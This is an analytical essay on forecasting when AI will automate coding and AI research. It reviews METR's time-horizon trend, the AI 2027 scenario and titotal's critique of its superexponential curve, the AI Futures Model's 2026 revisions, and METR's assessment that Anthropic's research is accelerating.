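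Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, half her median for the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

She did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included the roughly seven hours expected for February at the old rate of a doubling every seven months. She put more weight on the individual results. Of 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and converted a large game from one platform to another, jobs with very precise specifications that would take a person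 weeks or months.

Cotra's January forecast looks better than her March replacement when compared with METR's November measurement of 27 hours. That figure is slightly above her January median and well within her January range, while reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take almost two more doublings. The comparison is loose because METR used harder tasks in November and measured only public models. It still suggests that Cotra reacted too strongly in March to one new estimate that was high and very uncertain.

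Cotra also doubted whether horizons of several weeks would mean much. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split, and almost every year-long project consists of shorter pieces that different people can do at the same time. If that were fully true, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies of it managing the others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

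Kwa's note raises the related problem that METR's tasks involve no conversation with a manager or colleagues, whereas most human projects of several months do. Nobody has specified whether a model with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback along the way, so two forecasters could agree on the trend but mean different things by that horizon.

### From checkable tasks to other work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most paid work has neither. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Whether the trend supports such a claim depends on how well AI performs on tasks whose success is harder to check.

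Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks in their suite on 16 features of messy real work, such as a changing environment, limited resources or a need to coordinate in real time. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. But messiness did not appear to slow improvement, since on tasks shorter than an hour, the success rate had risen by the same 40 percentage points in the messier half of the suite as in the cleaner half.

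That is the best evidence for extending the trend, but the test covered only moderately messy tasks. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has since found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

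METR's follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential growth at very different levels. The Transformer article argues that these results are less independent than they look because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies tune their models for all of these benchmarks. It concludes that there are "too many correlated sources of error" for the agreement to count as confirmation. Kwa partly concedes the point about tuning, saying that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, and that METR would need to make more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

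A time horizon may not exist for some kinds of work, because the method requires tasks that get harder for AI as they take people longer. OpenAI found that in a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

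The November update included tasks that require judgement and give no quick feedback, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated the best recent evaluation designs, including those by Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two ratings show improvement but are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

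Epoch AI tested six recent models on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores evidently leave out something that matters for this work. Two of the Claude models did, however, reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

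The largest reported gap comes from AI companies' records of their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) takes the 80%-success horizons that OpenAI and Google found on internal tasks and compares them with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

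The horizons on METR's side of these ratios are other people's extrapolations from Epoch AI's benchmark index, not METR's own measurements. And if OpenAI counts the hours of its own experienced staff, the difference between insiders and contractors could explain a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a gap of about 2 to 7 times. Neither point would explain why the gap is growing, although four months is a short time to establish a growth rate.

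Kapoor, who also commented on METR's update, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed the attempt to measure them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible cause is reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take a year to show.

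The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the gap between the two kinds of work is constant or growing. A constant gap, like the one assumed earlier for visual computer-use tasks, only delays the date by a fixed amount. If the horizon for open-ended work is 33 times shorter, or about five doublings, and also doubles every 3.6 months, it lags by about 18 months. If it doubles more slowly, the delay is much longer. The table starts from METR's 27 hours and applies Naam's ratio of 33 as an illustration.

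| Kind of work | Present horizon | Doubling time | Time until a horizon of 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable software tasks | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| Open-ended work, constant gap | 49 minutes | 3.6 months | 2.3 years |
| Open-ended work, growing gap | 49 minutes | 7 months | 4.4 years |
| Open-ended work, growing gap | 49 minutes | 12 months | 7.6 years |

METR has measured the inputs in the top row, though estimating long tasks involves judgement. The doubling times in the bottom two rows are invented, because nobody has yet published a reliable one for open-ended work. The measured trend gives strong inductive support to forecasts of when AI will do month-long checkable software tasks. Extending those forecasts to all intellectual work also requires the growth rate for open-ended work, and the evidence from 2026 gives some reason to think that this rate is slower.

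Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so a premise about it needs a further step from capabilities to effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the timing of those effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, even a correct forecast of time horizons would give too early a date for the economic transformation that Cotra's definition requires.

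## AI 2027 and the dispute over the shape of the curve

METR extends its trend with a constant doubling time. Time horizons could also grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The widely read scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave this almost even odds. It described month by month how AI might take over all the coding at a leading AI company by March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

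### Two methods for dating a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the scenario's first milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive. A company has reached it if 5% of its compute could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to carry out experiments but need not be able to decide which ones are worth running.

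The first method extends METR's trend from the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80% success. For the first doubling, Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months (80% interval of 2.5 to 9), a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019–2025, its 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark. Each then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released.

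| Input or result | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Probability of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Probability of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Probability of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% |
| Median date, first method | 2027 | 2027 |
| Median date, second method | 2028 | 2027 |
| Median date, all things considered | 2030 | 2028 |

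(Horizons are in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year.)

The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. It then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between those problems and real work. Lifland's medians for the gaps total 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. He and Jurkovic could draw on trends for about 25 of those months, which cover longer tasks and lower costs. They estimated the other gaps "much less rigorously". Jurkovic allowed three months for AI to learn to work without automatic feedback, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18.

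Both methods also assume that AI speeds up AI research along the way. The blogger titotal, who later examined the code, found that removing this speed-up delayed Lifland's median in the second method by four years.

### How a shrinking doubling time reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons why doublings might speed up. METR's data showed faster growth since 2024, though from only a few models. They also thought that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because the skills needed for long projects carry over to longer ones. They were unsure whether this would hold for AI.

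In the superexponential case, they made each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, then:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as the doublings accumulate, so the total time never exceeds T / 0.1. If T is 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for the horizon after t months gives:

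horizon = starting horizon × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The bracket reaches zero at 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours, about 11 doublings.

| Each doubling takes | Months from 1 hour to 2,000 hours | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | 83 | never |
| The same time | 49 | never |
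| 5% less time | 39 | 90 |
| 10% less time | 31 | 45 |
| 15% less time | 25 | 30 |

The superexponential curve also makes the choice of threshold matter much less. Lifland's threshold of ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half. Starting from 15 minutes, the exponential curve takes 73 months to reach Lifland's threshold and 45 to reach Jurkovic's, a difference of more than two years. The 10% curve takes 37 and 29 months, a difference of eight months. This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic both got 2027 despite such different thresholds.

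### Two curves through the same data

METR measured a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. An exponential curve passes through both points if horizons double every 4.2 months. A curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before also passes through both if the first doubling takes 5.1 months. Between those dates, the two curves never differ by more than 23%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single recent model.

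The recent growth rate does not settle which curve is right either. Over the last 12 months of that period, the doubling time averages 4.2 months on the exponential curve and 3.8 on the other. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is closer to the second figure, but METR was using different tasks by then, and its earlier estimates of the doubling time had errors of 20% or more in either direction.

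The two forecasts first differ by a factor of two in about July 2027, when the horizon is 100 hours on the exponential and 200 hours on the 10% curve. To tell them apart then, METR would need many tasks of that length and reliable measurements of how long they take people. The 10% curve reaches 2,000 hours in early 2028 and becomes infinite around June 2029, while the exponential reaches 2,000 hours in January 2029.

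In June 2025, titotal showed the same thing with the data then available. Two curves, each with three parameters, fitted METR's points almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters fully accepted this point. By December 2025 they also agreed that the apparent speed-up in the data was weak evidence for a superexponential curve, and based their case on conceptual arguments.

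### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal, a computational physicist, went through the equations and the roughly 300 lines of code behind the forecast. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Their full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December 2025.

One objection to the formula was that the 10% curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date was still mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035. The forecasters replied that the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under the 10% rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years. This is a good answer to the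 nanosecond test, but the date of infinity still depends on just two numbers, the first doubling time and the 10%, and titotal was right that the 10% had neither a derivation nor a range of uncertainty. Lifland had by then added a range in a May 2025 update.

The first doubling time is not very stable either. Under the 10% rule, each month added to it delays the date when the curve reaches infinity by ten months. The forecasters' median estimate rose from 4.5 months in April 2025 to about 5.5 by the end of the year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then cut it to between 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, after new models stayed on the faster trend.

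titotal also ran the forecast backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. The equation for AI's effect on research implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The cause turned out to be a bug. Lifland put the current speed-up at about 1.1x and expected a superhuman coder to bring it to 8.5x. He meant to interpolate between the gains above 1x, but the code interpolated between the multipliers themselves. Halfway to the milestone, this gives:

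intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Fixing the bug moves the first method's median nine months later. With the fix, the 10% curve fits METR's past horizons better, and the exponential curve fits the earliest ones worse. The forecasters said the good fit was partly luck, since they had not run this check before publishing.

Lifland's May update had already moved his median in the first method from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of that shift came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, and another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested or inspired all the changes. With the bug fixed as well, the median is November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%. Almost all of the total 27-month shift came from repairing the model rather than from new data about AI.

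Two other criticisms stand. The forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. They replied that their text had listed those ranges, but basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and dropped it from their next model. They had also published a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from the model, and a separate error in the graph made the horizon rise too quickly in 2025.

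The central disagreement, over how much weight the superexponential curve deserves, remains open. In their reply, the forecasters wrote that they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument in their original paper.

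The argument is persuasive about the end of the curve, but a forecast of superhuman coders depends on the part between time horizons of an hour and a few months or years. Growth could stay exponential throughout that range and become superexponential later. The forecasters accept that this is conceivable but think a more gradual change is more likely.

The AI 2027 forecasters support an earlier bend in the curve by arguing that long projects draw repeatedly on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve at long tasks of every kind. titotal thought the opposite was at least as plausible for language models, since their training data includes far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. METR's own results offer little support for the forecasters' argument. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis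 of them, difficulty rose steadily with task length beyond half an hour, with no sign that later doublings were easier.

Lifland tried to estimate how much easier each doubling is than the last from his own experience of programming, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied about 7%, and comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. He did not consider this strong evidence. The difference between the two figures also suggests that a single percentage gives too much acceleration at short horizons and too little at long ones.

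The two sides also differ on how closely a model must match the past. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* traces many of their disagreements to this and finds titotal's standard too strict in several places. titotal wanted strong theory or a tested fit before anyone based decisions on a model. The forecasters answered that someone deciding whether to go to law school is already assuming something about when AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but the 10% is still a judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came close to saying so themselves in August 2026, when their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counted the dispute over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

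### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contains dated predictions, so its authors could check them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures how fast each quantity moved as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. It puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Accuracy varied considerably across the predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's speed-up of software research progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace, but one of the forecasters explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this mostly reflected a lower estimate of the initial speed-up.

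The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. A simple mean of the individual predictions gives 75%, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes in a footnote that seven of the 15 concerned compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that they had by then removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from the change in the list.

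A pace below 100% of the scenario's does not count against the forecasters' medians, which were later than the scenario. Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found this was true of superforecasters, AI experts and the public after comparing their predictions with 18 months of progress.

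The grade for time horizons bears most directly on the curve. Horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, and at 66% of the pace of the misdrawn graph. An exponential curve would have scored nearly as well as the first result if, for example, horizons doubled every 4.5 months and were graded against the 10% curve with the same first doubling, so that result is less of a success for the model than it looks.

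| Months since the start | Actual growth in the horizon | Months the 10% curve needs for the same growth | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4x | 8.6 | 95% |
| 18 | 16x | 15.5 | 86% |
| 27 | 64x | 21.1 | 78% |
| 36 | 256x | 25.6 | 71% |

After nine months, the superexponential forecast gets a grade of 95% even though its shape is wrong. The grade does not drop clearly until the third year, when the forecast date is close.

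Early results do say something about the doubling time, but even that depends on small choices. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, the implied doubling time is seven months. Counting from the forecast's publication in April, it is just over five. (The forecasters' reply gives about four, because it counts 3.2 months between April and August instead of 4.2.)

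If the scenario's later events are late by the same proportion as those already graded, a pace of 75% puts a slightly easier coding milestone in mid-2027, and 60% puts it in early 2028. But the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027 because AI takes over AI research, and results from 2025 provide little evidence about that. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether such a takeoff would begin in 2027.

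*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a METR estimate to conclude in November that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. If that is right, time horizons should start to grow faster than exponentially whether or not long tasks are inherently easier to learn. An upward bend in the curve in 2027 would then support the scenario's dates, but it could confirm the 10% rule only if researchers separated the effect of faster research from the effect of task length.

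## The AI Futures Model and its revisions in 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced both of its old methods with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single model that covers progress from today's coding tools to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

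The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Within a year, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues forecast that a milestone harder than the Automated Coder would probably arrive in 2027.

### From a time horizon to a compute requirement

The model tracks progress in effective compute, so it requires an estimate of how much an Automated Coder would need. The December version based this estimate on METR's time horizons. The forecaster enters the time horizon's present doubling time, the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. The model then uses the present growth rate of effective compute to calculate how much effective compute each doubling takes.

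Suppose the best model has a one-hour horizon at 80% success, horizons double every 5.5 months, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. A doubling then costs 0.46 orders of magnitude (5.5 divided by 12). A horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours, is 12.6 doublings away:

12.6 × 0.46 ≈ 5.8 orders of magnitude

If each doubling takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude of compute than the one before, the total is 3.4 orders of magnitude, and the compute requirement is about 250 times lower. No dataset settles which of these is right, as the dispute over *AI 2027* showed. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

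The rest of the model determines how fast effective compute grows. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model combines AI and human coding labour, treating tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit total coding output. Coding labour and compute produce experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute again. After the Automated Coder, the model gives more weight to "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

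The share of coding that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default. A curve that levelled off at 100% would never quite reach full automation. Kwa calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary".

The AI Futures Project attributes a significant part of the three-to-five-year delay to its assumption of smaller speedups before AI can do all the coding. In November 2026, METR's evidence from Anthropic cast doubt on that assumption.

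### April 2026: faster doublings and a shorter required horizon

By April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed METR's new task suite and its results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the reasons. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Both figures are close to METR's measurements, though part of the faster trend came from the change of tasks.

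Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one year, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Opus 4.6 was not an Automated Coder, so the required horizon could not be measured from its results. There is still a case for the cut, because a shorter measured horizon might be enough for the whole job if a model can already complete some projects that take people weeks.

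The two changes can be compared in a simple projection from a one-hour horizon that leaves out any speedup from AI research.

| Doubling time at the start | Horizon required | Months, if doublings stay the same length | Months, if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 | 40 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 | 29 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 60 | 38 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 | 27 |

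The shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by 19 or 11 months, and the shorter required horizon alone by 9 or 3 months. Most of Kokotajlo's shift of about a year and a half therefore probably came from the doubling time, which is the input based on measurements. Lifland's revision also suggests this, because his median moved at least as far and the update mentions no cut to his required horizon.

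The forecasters also used some less formal evidence. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the forecasters respect also kept predicting automated AI research even sooner, and the forecasters gave this a little weight.

### August 2026: engineers' speed and company revenue

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or "whether any finite value would". Four months earlier, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of that horizon by a factor of three. The forecasters kept the horizon method but added two others, and now preferred one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

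Uplift has no effect at 1x, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The other rows change one input at a time.

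| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | spring 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

This method's estimate depends little on the uplift required (a median of 32x in the full model), which is its main advantage over time horizons. But it depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, and Kokotajlo took 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x.

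Several people doubted that engineers can estimate their own uplift. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and how hard it generally is to get calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its staff do everything four times faster.

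Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions, and AI-written code could easily use more lines to do the same work.

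The doubling time has the same problem. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had a "subjective sense" that growth was slower.

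The third method relates the leading company's revenue to its models' capabilities, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain in ECI, which represents about a year's progress. Companies report revenue in dollars, which makes it easier to measure than uplift, but the forecaster must still guess how much a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder.

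Even the growth rate depends on the company. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) put OpenAI's growth at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's at 10x. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used 5x to 7x.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement is some evidence for that date. But he chose all the inputs himself, and the three methods feed into the same model of how effective compute grows. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously confirming their existing views.

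Kokotajlo's final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The upper ends of their 80% intervals were further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively. All three used the same model and evidence, so the differences came from the inputs they chose and the adjustments they made to the output.

The update also defined the dates as forecasts of what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. Until August, some of the forecasters had been making that assumption even though their documentation implied the opposite.

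### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that only most of the team held this view.

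The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

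The estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later rate look more impressive than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Unreleased internal models make a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely, but outsiders cannot test them, and METR worked from records without trying the models itself.

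METR guessed that AI caused "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that AI let people try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

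Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The public can't inspect the basis for the 80%, which is an expert guess. The 1.9x is a measured input, and METR could partly state its error.

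Anthropic's figures were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, and the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

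### From twice as fast to a 1.7-fold speedup

In November, Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into a 1.7x speedup due to AI alone. Applying AI's 80% share to the part of the 1.9x that exceeds the old rate gives almost the same number:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The result is sensitive to both inputs.

| Overall pace compared with the old rate | Speedup due to AI, if its share is 50% | Speedup due to AI, if its share is 80% |
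|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, METR's low figure | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x, with all developers' models | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x, METR's main analysis | 1.45x | 1.7x |
| 3x, METR's high figure | 2x | 2.6x |

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November below 4%. Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. His forecast would have been right if the low figures in the table were correct, so how surprising the result is depends on how much one trusts METR's central estimates.

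An uncertain measurement should not completely override a low prior probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true speedup is either 1.7x, with a prior of 4%, or 1.2x. The probability of 1.7x rises to 17% if METR's findings are five times as likely at 1.7x as at 1.2x, and to 68% if they are 50 times as likely. The redactions make it hard for an outsider to choose between five and 50. A prior of 4% also depended on the model that produced it, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model had gone wrong somewhere, though they could not say with confidence where.

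Cotra (2026), who had not seen the unredacted report, worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must be working to double the pace of progress. Software is only one source of growth in effective compute. If it supplied half to two thirds of previous growth and training compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

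Research also needs compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and compute matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raised this to about 10x because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic staff gave an average of about 12x for the best internal model.

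The match is encouraging but weak. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra assumed the square-root relationship. If the exponent on labour were 0.35 instead of 0.5, a 2x to 3x acceleration would require researchers to work 7 to 23 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

### Six routes to a Superhuman AI Researcher

Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In the November update, all the authors expected one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down by a lot. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report influenced them most, and they supported the new date with several calculations.

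| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 | METR's assessment and the model's other inputs |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress and a simplified version of the same model |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Benchmark scores, with either staff reports or an assumption that automation began within the past year |
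| Share of R&D tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | A graph published by Anthropic |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | 2027 | An assumption that software can improve itself ever faster on fixed hardware |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 | Staff reports |

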